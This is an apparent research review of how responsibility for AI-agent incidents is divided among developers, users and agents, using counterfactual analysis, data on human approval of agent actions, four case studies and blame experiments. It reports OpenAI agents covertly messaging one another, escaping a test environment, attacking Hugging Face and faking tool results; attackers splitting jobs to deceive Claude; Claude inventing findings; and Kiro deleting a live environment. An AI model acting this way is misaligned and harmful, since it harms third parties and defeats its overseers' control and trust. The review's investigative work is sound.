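That difference is what the company needs for deciding how to word future instructions. An investigator has a question about the past: given that the agent destroyed the records, what is the chance that the limit would have saved them? Pearl calls this the probability of necessity. Here it is

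(0.30 − 0.10) / 0.30 = 2/3

For example, if 30 of 100 runs end in a loss with the original instruction, only 10 would with the limit. If the limit never causes a loss that would not otherwise have happened, those 10 are among the original 30, and the limit would have prevented the other 20. Chockler and Halpern's example of the insecticide and the cold used the same arithmetic.

The limit might occasionally cause a loss, though. An agent that has to make a backup first could overwrite the only good copy with an empty file. Some of the 10 losses would then come from the 70 runs that originally went well, so the limit would have prevented more than 20 of the 30 original losses. If the two rates are right, the probability is therefore at least 2/3, and it is exactly 2/3 if the limit never causes harm.

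These rates are uncertain, however. With 40 runs of each version, the 95% interval for the probability of necessity is about 5% to 88%. With 400 runs of each and the same rates, it would shrink to between 54% and 76%.

Even a precise figure would not be the manager's share of the loss. Suppose the company also ran the agent 40 times with the original instruction but without deletion rights, and lost nothing. The probability that the deployer's grant of rights was necessary would then be close to 1. Added to the 2/3 for the manager's instruction, the total is well over 1, as is often the case with degrees of responsibility. The manager's figure also depends on the alternative used for comparison: it is 2/3 compared with a more careful instruction, but would be 1 compared with no instruction at all.

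All of this assumes that the reruns reproduce the original circumstances. The company needs the same version of the model, the same saved notes and the same web pages, but the developer may have withdrawn the model or somebody may have edited the pages. If the agent exchanged emails with people during the run, those people would have to reply as they did before or, if the agent's message changes, as they would have replied to the new one. Repeating a 20-hour run 80 times also takes 1,600 hours of running time. Restarting from a point partway through, as Shen and colleagues did, takes much less time, but it keeps everything before that point fixed, so it can't test the effect of the instruction that started the run.

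A company that can't run a faithful replay has to rely more on the original trace, including any reasoning the model wrote down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicates that this reasoning is a less complete record of what models are doing than it used to be.

### Keeping the luck the same

Another drawback of rerunning an agent is that chance conditions change from run to run. Suppose the storage service was slow on the afternoon of the accident, and the agent deleted the volume only after its search for a backup timed out. We want to know what effect the limit would have had that afternoon, but the service will run at normal speed during most reruns.

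Stelios Triantafyllou, Goran Radanovic and colleagues study how to answer such questions when several agents act over many steps. They use structural causal models in which each agent's choice, and each change in the surroundings, depends on the current situation and a random term. They infer which values of the random terms could have produced the recorded events, then change one action, keep those values fixed and calculate what would have followed.

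*Agent-Specific Effects* (2024) uses this approach to measure how much of an action's effect passes through a particular agent. It calculates what would have happened if that agent had responded as though the action had been different, while everyone else responded to what really happened. In the example of the six-step team, the planner put the wrong volume on the deletion list. The checker approved the script without looking and would have approved a correct list too, so none of the planner's effect passed through the checker. If the executor had responded as though the volume were not on the list, the records would have survived, so all of the effect passed through the executor.

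The researchers tested their method on a simulation of sepsis treatment in which an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2025), a later paper from the same group, also separates an action's effect through agents' later choices from its effect through the surroundings. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the effect through later choices among the agents.

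Long runs raise the problem that an agent may be able to manipulate its own responsibility score. Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Radanovic argued in 2022, in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, that a measure of responsibility should take this into account. For example, under Chockler and Halpern's formula, an agent that sends one fatal command has a degree of responsibility of 1 for that command. If it sends the same command ten times, and any one of them would have been enough, each command has degree 1/10. Scoring each step separately would therefore make the more persistent agent look less responsible.

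These methods work in simulations, where researchers can write equations for how the agents and their surroundings behave. Nobody has such equations for a language model with access to the web. Even knowing exactly how often a model takes each action would not be enough, because different equations can produce the same frequencies but give different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. For now, investigators of real accidents will mostly have to rely on reruns.

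### How closely do people watch?

The manager in the storage case wrote the instruction and also approved the clean-up. How much that approval contributed depends partly on how carefully people review agents' requests.

Most of the public evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This gives users real control if they are watching and the agent hasn't yet done anything irreversible, such as deleting data.

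People also supervised complex tasks less closely. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks give an agent the most opportunity to choose means that nobody foresaw.

When Claude Code asks for permission, users say yes 97% of the time, according to Anthropic. Most of these requests are probably harmless, and if nearly all of them are, the high approval rate is fine. To find out whether people notice dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50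 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own customer records might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for its alternative, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% fits the common experience of clicking through warnings after seeing dozens in a day.

Even with thin review, the manager had formal control over the deletion. Their approval was a but-for cause, since clicking "no" would have saved the records. But if a typical tester had been in the manager's place, the deletion would still have gone ahead about 86% of the time.

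The manager's knowledge is weaker still. A click shows that the request was on the screen but is little evidence that the manager understood it. A manager who has already seen fifty harmless requests that afternoon has a better excuse than John, who ignored a single, conspicuous, easily read warning beside the treadmill button. Part of the responsibility then moves to whoever decided how many requests to send and how to word them. By Porter and colleagues' standard, carefully reviewing hundreds of technical commands a day may not be an achievable role.

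People do better when the question is more general. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. These figures suggest that people read plans, but they don't measure how many dangers people catch, because users may reject a plan only as a matter of taste. If the storage agent had asked the manager to approve the rule "delete every volume that nobody has opened for 90 days", the manager would have had a fair chance of spotting the problem. But approving a plan doesn't protect against methods the agent chooses later, when part of the plan fails.

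In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for many Claude Code users, which may make dangerous commands rarer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the check. Users were not randomly assigned to these groups, and people who choose manual approval may do different work. In the experiment with the testers, however, the check did far better than the humans on the same commands.

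The change also moves control from the user to the developer. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, and in ordinary use nobody would have asked the user about those. That user has less control over the harmful step, and knows less about it, than an inattentive approver did, even if the company's records are safer overall. The user still chooses which jobs to leave to the check. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so a manager who read that advice and still relied on the check when the agent worked on customer records would have a weak excuse.

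The developer may not be able to see the whole run either. Anthropic can follow complete sessions in Claude Code, but it has no reliable way to link separate requests from agents its customers have built. Its models could produce every command in a harmful run without anyone at the company being able to tell that the commands were connected.

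## What have real incidents shown about who contributed what?

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI did not find out until a week after the attack had ended. The facts were given in the cloud-storage case, but after a real incident investigators have to work out who set the goal, who chose the means, who granted access and who could have stopped the harm. They can learn only as much as the surviving records allow.

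### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion that a system of AI agents carried out from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and credentials. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, and it used an AI model to turn the log into a timeline in hours instead of days. (The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because the log was full of real attack commands.)

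The log showed what the agents had done but not whose they were. Hugging Face wrongly supposed that somebody had either tricked a commercial model into helping or used an unrestricted open model. As late as July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could report only that some AI agent framework was behind the breach.

OpenAI also did not know at first where the attack had come from. According to its August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents misbehaving in one of the company's own tests. On July 20 the staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had saved on an outside service, and they told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials because its attacker had stolen them, and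 its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models. The two companies made the connection only by comparing records, a search that proposals for agent identifiers aim to shorten.

OpenAI had set the agents' goal in a test called ExploitGym, which requires an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the instructions allowed agents to exploit only the intended weakness, so attacking Hugging Face was outside the task.

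The goal still contributed to the attack. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A test without impossible tasks would have given the agents much less reason to cheat. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and let many agents run for days.

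The agents chose the means. OpenAI intended them to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other through a shared service for installing software. About 700 of those later attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

The investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, mostly from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could also read the agents' reasoning, found that about 60% of a sample of 100 agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked,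 while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. An AI classified the agents' motives, and METR had no time to check the classifications carefully.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a general method for working out the right flag, so they didn't need anyone's solutions to produce it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a check on how they had obtained the flag. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not installed such a check. The attack therefore depended partly on a mistaken belief about the test, and the ExploitGym paper was one of the attack's causes, even though its authors did nothing wrong.

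Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one refused to take part, and a few avoided particular steps, but METR found none that tried to alert a human. Beckers's definition of responsibility depends on what an agent believed, and notes like these are unusually direct evidence of that.

Even counting the participants is difficult. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", while METR counts 700. With 700 agents, OpenAI's Shapley share would be 1/701 if every agent was necessary for the attack and 700/701 if any one of them would have been enough. Hundreds of agents copied techniques that a few had discovered, so the real case falls between these two, and no percentage for OpenAI would mean much.

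### Reduced safeguards and missed warnings

Several parties made the agents' access possible. OpenAI connected them to the software service, which had a flaw that its vendor didn't know about. Some Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed on the internet, and a cloud company's customer was running an application that required no login. Hugging Face's system for processing datasets also had weaknesses.

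OpenAI had also deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. After the incident, it tested how often agents compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and harness from its products. A fall of that size means that if an agent broke out in a single run, the probability that the product set-up would have prevented it (the "probability of necessity") is at least 0.99.

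But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose 1,000 of them would have compromised something. A hundredfold reduction would still leave ten, and hundreds of agents copied what a single agent had discovered. The lighter set-up probably made the attack much larger, but an attack might have happened without it.

OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests would have flagged the agents' ordinary work on ExploitGym, so asking what would have happened with the filters on is close to asking what would have happened without the test. A more useful comparison is with the same test run in a better-sealed environment, with somebody watching.

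People at OpenAI saw warning signs. On May 26 an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On June 27 an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service to communicate and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after the service crashed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents were on the internet again.

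According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know how significant the messages were. The knowledge was divided, as it was between the two agents in the volume 7 example. Perhaps no single employee knew enough to cancel the tests, but the company, treated as one party, knew before July 7 that agents in this test had attacked its systems. It had no specific reason to expect an attack on Hugging Face, so whether it foresaw enough to be blameworthy depends on how specific the foresight has to be. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

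OpenAI also calculates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the team might not have stopped the agents in response. The run continued after the June 27 alert reached people.

Some of OpenAI's contribution came even earlier. Training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating. For example, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it instead, and training reinforced this. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. Rebuilding the software service on July 6 erased the agents' old messages but not what the model had learned while the message board existed. An investigator with a complete trace of the attack would still have to examine months of training to find this cause.

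The trace was also imperfect. The three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. In more than 7% of these, agents had made a tool call return a false result. The examples the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. They also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and expect it made errors they missed.

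A more serious limitation is the scope OpenAI set for them. They were asked about the agents' behaviour between June 26 and July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. They were not asked to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI investigated. So outsiders have checked much of the evidence about what the agents contributed, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI. That matters for answering Schneier's question of why nobody has charged the company with a computer crime.

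### Most of the work, but not most of the blame

Agents also did most of the work in a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. They worked for people who intended the harm, whereas OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them.

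The human operators chose the targets. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and their software divided each attack into technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data. The operators approved the step from exploring a system to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of which data to take.

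Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10–20% of the total effort. It bases this on the campaign's speed, request volume and patterns of activity. At its peak, the campaign ran several operations per second, too fast for a person to have directed each one. But Anthropic's report does not define a unit of work or explain how the company calculated the percentages from these observations.

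In one example from the report, Claude works for one to four hours and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude works for two to six hours and the person spends five to twenty minutes. The person therefore contributes roughly 1% to 14% of the total time, presumably an even smaller share of the requests, and 100% of the approvals.

The number of human decisions is equally hard to determine. Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Claims "90% Autonomous" AI Hacking Campaign* quotes Anthropic as saying that only "4-6 critical decision points" required a person. Anthropic's full report gives no such count, though it describes several kinds of approval. A low figure also depends on what counts as one decision. Approving an attack on a system may count as one decision, but it authorises everything Claude does until the next approval.

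Whatever the right percentage is, it measures who carried out the work and implies little about blame. AI did nearly all the execution even in the ordinary conversations that Kim and colleagues studied, so a figure of 80–90% for a largely automated attack is not surprising. Suppose a thief hires movers to empty a neighbour's house by telling them it is his own. The movers do nearly all the work, but the thief deserves the blame because he chose the house and lied to them. The lie makes him more blameworthy, even though it means he does less of the work himself.

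The operators' choice of target was also a but-for cause of the attack on that organisation. If the software really waited for their approvals, each approval was a but-for cause of what followed. Anthropic contributed too, since it built a model that treated the story as true. It also had the power to stop the campaign. It noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation.

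PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that outside critics, including Dan Tentler, were sceptical of the estimate. According to Winsome Marketing, researchers wondered why malicious hackers were getting so much better results from AI than everybody else. This objection is much weaker now that agents have broken into Hugging Face with no human directing them, but model capabilities in July 2026 do not confirm a percentage for 2025.

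A better objection, suggested by Anthropic's own report, is that the true human share of the effort could easily be above 20%. The company could see only what happened in Claude, not the hours the operators spent building their software or studying what they had stolen. It also found that Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which is hard to do in a review of two to ten minutes.

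### When the AI tool belongs to the victim

An AI tool can also contribute to a crime against its owner. In October 2026 thieves stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports the company's account. In June an employee downloaded a tampered tool, and Binance later replaced the device and changed the credentials. In September another engineer downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a job that didn't exist. On October 20 the attackers used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two developers' systems. Nine days later they moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five Binance wallets in four minutes. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea rejects the accusation.

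*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) also lists the AI tool among the means the hackers used. How much the AI contributed depends on what it did and whether the hackers needed it. It chose some of the means if they gave it a goal and it found its own way into the developers' systems, but it was more like a stolen key than a participant if it only passed on commands they typed. The hackers already controlled a computer inside the company. If they could have reached the developers by another route, the tool fails the but-for test, even though it was part of how the theft happened.

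None of this makes the thieves less to blame, because they set the goal and worked towards it for months. Binance contributed by deciding what the tool could reach and who could use it. It also had a chance to notice the intrusion between October 20 and October 29. A company can be the victim of a crime and still owe its customers an explanation, and Binance has said it will repay those affected.

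### "User error" or "AI error"?

The dispute at Amazon is over whether the AI mattered at all. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs stopped working in one region. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that the outage had lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's account, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

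Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, adds a detail that fits both accounts. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human mistake had made broader than expected.

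If these accounts are right, the outage had at least two causes, since either narrower permissions or a different choice by Kiro would have prevented it. "User error" and "AI error" can therefore both be true descriptions of what caused it. "Not AI" makes more sense as a claim about blame, since on the usual view Kiro can't be blamed for anything, but readers will naturally take it as a claim about causes.

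Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon's description of the AI's involvement as a "coincidence". Amazon's main argument is that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with a person making the change by hand. This is surely true, but it matters how likely it was. Suppose that, with the same permissions, Kiro would delete the environment in 20 out of 100 attempts at the job, and an engineer would do so in 1. The probability that using Kiro was necessary for the outage would then be at least 0.95, even though a person could make the same mistake. If engineers would delete the environment as often as Kiro, Amazon's description would be much more accurate.

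Amazon could estimate these rates with repeated runs in a copy of the system. Amazon has already written an internal review of the outage, according to the Financial Times. Publishing it would at least show what Kiro's instructions were and whether anyone foresaw the deletion.

The missing approvals also might not have saved the system. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If two reviewers each caught the same share independently, at least one would object about 25% of the time. Engineers responsible for a live system would probably do better, but both could still miss the problem.

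Amazon is accountable whether the cause is labeled "user error" or "AI error", because it made the agent, put it to work and employed the people who used it. The label matters more for selling Kiro, because customers who hear "user error" will check their own settings, but may choose a different product if they hear "AI error".

### The answers side by side

| | Hugging Face | Espionage campaign | Binance | Amazon |
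|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | OpenAI, for a much narrower task | The operators | The thieves | Amazon's engineers |
| Who chose the means? | The agents | Mostly Claude, between human approvals | The thieves, perhaps with some choices by the AI tool | Kiro, according to the Financial Times' sources |
| Who granted access? | OpenAI, with security flaws elsewhere | The operators, using stolen credentials | Binance, which gave its tool access to internal systems | Amazon's staff, by mistake |
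| Who could have stopped it? | OpenAI before the attack, Hugging Face during it | The operators and Anthropic | Binance | Amazon's engineers |
| What record is there? | Both companies' logs and the agents' reasoning, partly checked by outsiders | Anthropic's records of Claude's activity | Binance's investigation | An internal review and conflicting statements |

Agents chose most of the methods in both the Hugging Face attack and the espionage campaign, but the spies wanted and approved the break-ins, while OpenAI's instructions ruled out the attack on Hugging Face. Measuring only how much the AI did would make the two cases look similar. An investigator also needs to know what the people asked for, what they knew and what they let continue.

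An agent's permissions may be the best place to begin an investigation. To find out why an agent chose a step, investigators have to interpret its reasoning or rerun it many times. Permissions are easier to establish because they are usually set before the agent starts, and the settings may survive even if the agent has tampered with its own trace. They also lead investigators to the people who granted them. At Amazon, it should be possible to identify who gave Kiro such broad permissions, even if nobody ever works out why it decided to start again from nothing.

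The companies that hold the records also have an interest in how people read them. Anthropic's estimate of 80–90% makes its model look powerful as well as dangerous, and Amazon's explanation protects a product. Both accounts may be right, but outsiders can't recalculate the estimate or inspect Kiro's permissions. METR and Redwood could correct Hugging Face's account of what the agents were trying to do because they had records of the agents' reasoning, but they had no comparable record of the June 27 conversation in which OpenAI's staff decided to let the run continue.

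## How do people divide blame between humans and AI?

Amazon could argue with its critics about "user error" partly because few people had seen the evidence. In psychology experiments, everyone gets the same evidence. Researchers invent an incident, describe what each party did, and ask participants who caused it and who is to blame. The answers indicate how the public, including future jurors, might react to a real accident, but they don't establish who was responsible.

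### Experiments with a hacked bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments based on one story. A user asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen them.

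In the first experiment, 50 participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and Brown 42. The blame ratings were similar, at 78 and 45. Participants also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party, and the average without Brown was 38 out of 100. The but-for test would put this at 0 if nobody else had made such a request. Perhaps participants assumed that another user would eventually have made one.

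The second experiment varied how much Brown decided. He either told the AI to get the money by hacking the bank, asked only for money, or merely mentioned that he hoped to fund a political campaign. After the last of these, the AI decided that money would increase its own influence. These are the average causal ratings from this experiment and two later ones:

| What participants read | User | AI | Developer |
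|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the hacking | 82 | 62 | Not mentioned |
| The user asked only for money | 51 | 80 | Not mentioned |
| The AI chose the goal as well | 48 | 78 | Not mentioned |
| The user ordered the hacking, and the developer had ignored a warning | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| The user asked only for money, and the developer had tested too little | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| The user ordered the hacking, and the AI had two parts | 89 | Language model 52, tool 57 | Not mentioned |
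| The user asked only for money, and the AI had two parts | 25 | Language model 69, tool 78 | Not mentioned |

Participants blamed Brown much less, and the AI much more, when the AI chose to hack. Brown's blame rating was 87 when he ordered the hacking and 50 when he only asked for money, while the AI's rose from 47 to 74. The ratings barely changed when the AI chose the goal as well. Brown's was still 49, although he had only talked about his ambitions. Participants may have wanted a human to answer for the crime, or they may have picked the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

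When Brown ordered the hacking, participants saw him as more of a cause than the AI that carried it out. Carro and Lagnado contrast this with an experiment by Cheung and colleagues where both parties were human and people generally chose the one who carried out the order. A person who obeys a criminal order could have refused, but people may think of an obedient AI as the user's instrument.

In the third experiment, the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. When the AI told him to hack the bank, Brown's causal rating was 84 and the AI's was 56. When the AI told him only to make money and hacking was his own idea, his rating was 93 and the AI's was 27. The human's causal rating was always higher than that of an AI in the same role, by 13 to 26 points, and the human's blame rating was higher by 20 to 40 points.

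The fourth experiment added the developer. In the version where Brown ordered the crime, the developer had learned from tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants thought the developer could foresee the losses better than Brown could (81 against 71), even though Brown had asked for the hacking.

In the version where Brown asked only for money, the developer had not done enough testing. Participants gave Brown a lower causal rating than in the story without a developer (38 instead of 51) and blamed him less (36 instead of 50). This is odd because the new story also gave Brown a new fault, leaving the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The developer's carelessness seems to have partly excused Brown but not the AI, whose ratings did not change reliably.

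The fifth experiment described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his causal rating was 25, half his rating when the AI was a single system. Dividing the AI into parts also reduced the manager's share in the Shapley calculations, but those shares had to add up to 1. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated everyone separately, so they could have kept Brown's rating the same. When Brown had ordered the hacking, dividing the AI made little difference.

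Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI into two parts lowered its causal rating from 80 to 69. But 69 is the rating for the language model alone, and the average for the two parts is about 74, so the fall was probably smaller.

Some of these comparisons are weaker evidence because participants were not randomly assigned to the stories being compared. Carro and Lagnado recruited new people for the later experiments and compared them with participants from the second one. The new participants were also older, with an average age of about 45 instead of 38. The age difference probably can't explain a fall from 51 to 25, but it might explain some of the developer's smaller effect on Brown.

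Some of the reported sample sizes are inconsistent. The second experiment recruited 159 people, but its three groups add up to 162. The third experiment lists groups of 78 and 82, while its statistics imply 82 and 86. These look like reporting errors and are too small to overturn the main results. A more important limitation is that all the participants lived in the UK or the US and read versions of one invented crime, in which there was no doubt about what anyone had done.

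### Why other experiments give different answers

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver at a junction with poor visibility, where an approaching car has priority. If switched on, an AI assistant warns the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100.

If the cars crashed, participants held the driver 28 points less responsible and the AI 47 points more responsible with the assistant on than with it off. The driver's rating was still 68 points higher than the AI's. This is compatible with the bank experiments, because the assistant only gave a warning and the driver chose how to respond.

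People rated the AI's responsibility 86 points higher for avoiding an accident than for failing to prevent one. When an accident was avoided, they rated the AI about as responsible as the driver. A company whose AI tool contributes to both successes and failures might therefore get a lot of credit for the successes while its customers take most of the blame for the failures.

By contrast, in a follow-up with 194 participants, switching on an ordinary warning system without AI did not make it seem more responsible for the crash. Yet participants in both studies described the assistant as a tool. Apparently people will hold something responsible if it is described as AI, even when they consider it only a tool.

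*Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, by Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, also found that participants assigned more of the responsibility to a human with the final say. Fifty participants watched 16 simulated commutes in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. The human knew which roads were closed, and the AI knew where the traffic jams were. During each trip, the AI asked once whether to change drivers, and the human decided.

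Tsirtsis and colleagues predicted the human's responsibility with the formula

R = a + bE + cS + dES

where E is how strongly one would have expected the human to make the other choice, given what they knew, and S is the probability that the other choice would have got them there on time. The researchers fitted a, b, c and d to the ratings. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings of the human. For the AI, a similar model reached only 0.64, while simply counting how long the AI had driven reached 0.96.

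People may judge a human by what that person could have decided and an AI by how much it did. If so, a long trace full of AI activity would raise the AI's rating but have little effect on the rating of the manager who approved the job. But the evidence is thin. The AI's average ratings barely varied between trips. And although the formula best predicted the human's average ratings, driving time alone was the best predictor for 21 of the 50 participants, more than any other model.

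*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports that working with an AI makes a human seem more responsible, whereas the driving assistant made the human seem less responsible. In four experiments, about 1,800 people read about a bank employee who processed loans with a partner. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against some applicants, and it was unclear whose fault it was. Participants rated the employee's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher out of 100 when the partner was an AI than when it was another person. The effect held even when participants had to imagine being the employee.

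Both results can be true because the comparisons are different. Longin and colleagues compared drivers with and without an AI's help, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. Either kind of partner may reduce a person's share of the responsibility, but an AI may reduce it less than a human colleague would. An employee who moves from a human team to an AI team could then get more blame without more control, which is one way to end up in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

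Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to choose than a human colleague, and this statistically accounted for the extra responsibility. Their views on how much of a mind the AI had did not account for it. The researchers did not publish an analysis plan in advance, so this explanation needs an independent test.

By contrast, *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found that people blame an AI more if they think it has a mind. In one of its three studies, participants who read that an AI was a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog blamed it more for a wrongdoing, rating its blame at 3.0 rather than 2.4 on a seven-point scale. The disagreement with Nyilasy and colleagues may be partly about terminology, because Joo's measure of mind included whether the AI could plan and make intentional decisions, which is close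 to what others call autonomy.

The response scale also affects how much responsibility people assign to AI. In two of Joo's studies, participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company, the government and, in one study, the team managing the AI. The AI's average share was between 6% and 10%, far below the 80 that Carro and Lagnado's participants gave it. When people rate each party separately, they can give every party 80, which is impossible when the ratings must add up to 100%.

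The scale could also explain Joo's evidence of scapegoating. When participants divided 100% of the blame, giving the AI a name and a guitar raised its share from 6% to 10%, while the company's share fell from 29% to 23%. These differences were barely statistically significant on a test that looked only for a change in the predicted direction. When participants rated each party on a separate scale, the company's blame did not fall. Because the shares had to total 100%, a larger share for the AI meant a smaller share for someone else, which may account for much of the apparent scapegoating.

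### Vague goals and cheating

If people are blamed less when they ask for money without saying how to get it, they may also find it easier to ask that way when they want something dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with die rolls in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

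Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a machine in one of three ways. They could state which number to report for each roll, choose one of three sets of examples for it to learn from, or set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Participants using the dial could favor profit without telling the machine to lie.

| How participants reported the rolls | Chose honesty |
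|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine exact rules | About 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants, and a second with 801 gave very similar results even though participants could choose whether to delegate.

The figure for the dial is hard to interpret because only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so someone who picked a position at random would have looked honest 14% of the time. But random choices can't explain the whole pattern, since about 75% of people chose an honest set of six rules, which would rarely happen by chance. The dial probably encouraged cheating, though the difference between 75% and 15% may exaggerate how much.

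Köbis and colleagues think vague interfaces make cheating feel less immoral by letting people avoid spelling it out. This is plausible, but participants' answers to questions about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern. The stakes were also tiny, and people might be more careful with an instruction that could get them fired.

Vagueness seems to matter more than whether the recipient is a machine. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no reliable difference between instructions for humans and those for machines. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, participants did ask machines for slightly more cheating. They intended machines to declare 83% of the income and human agents to declare 85%.

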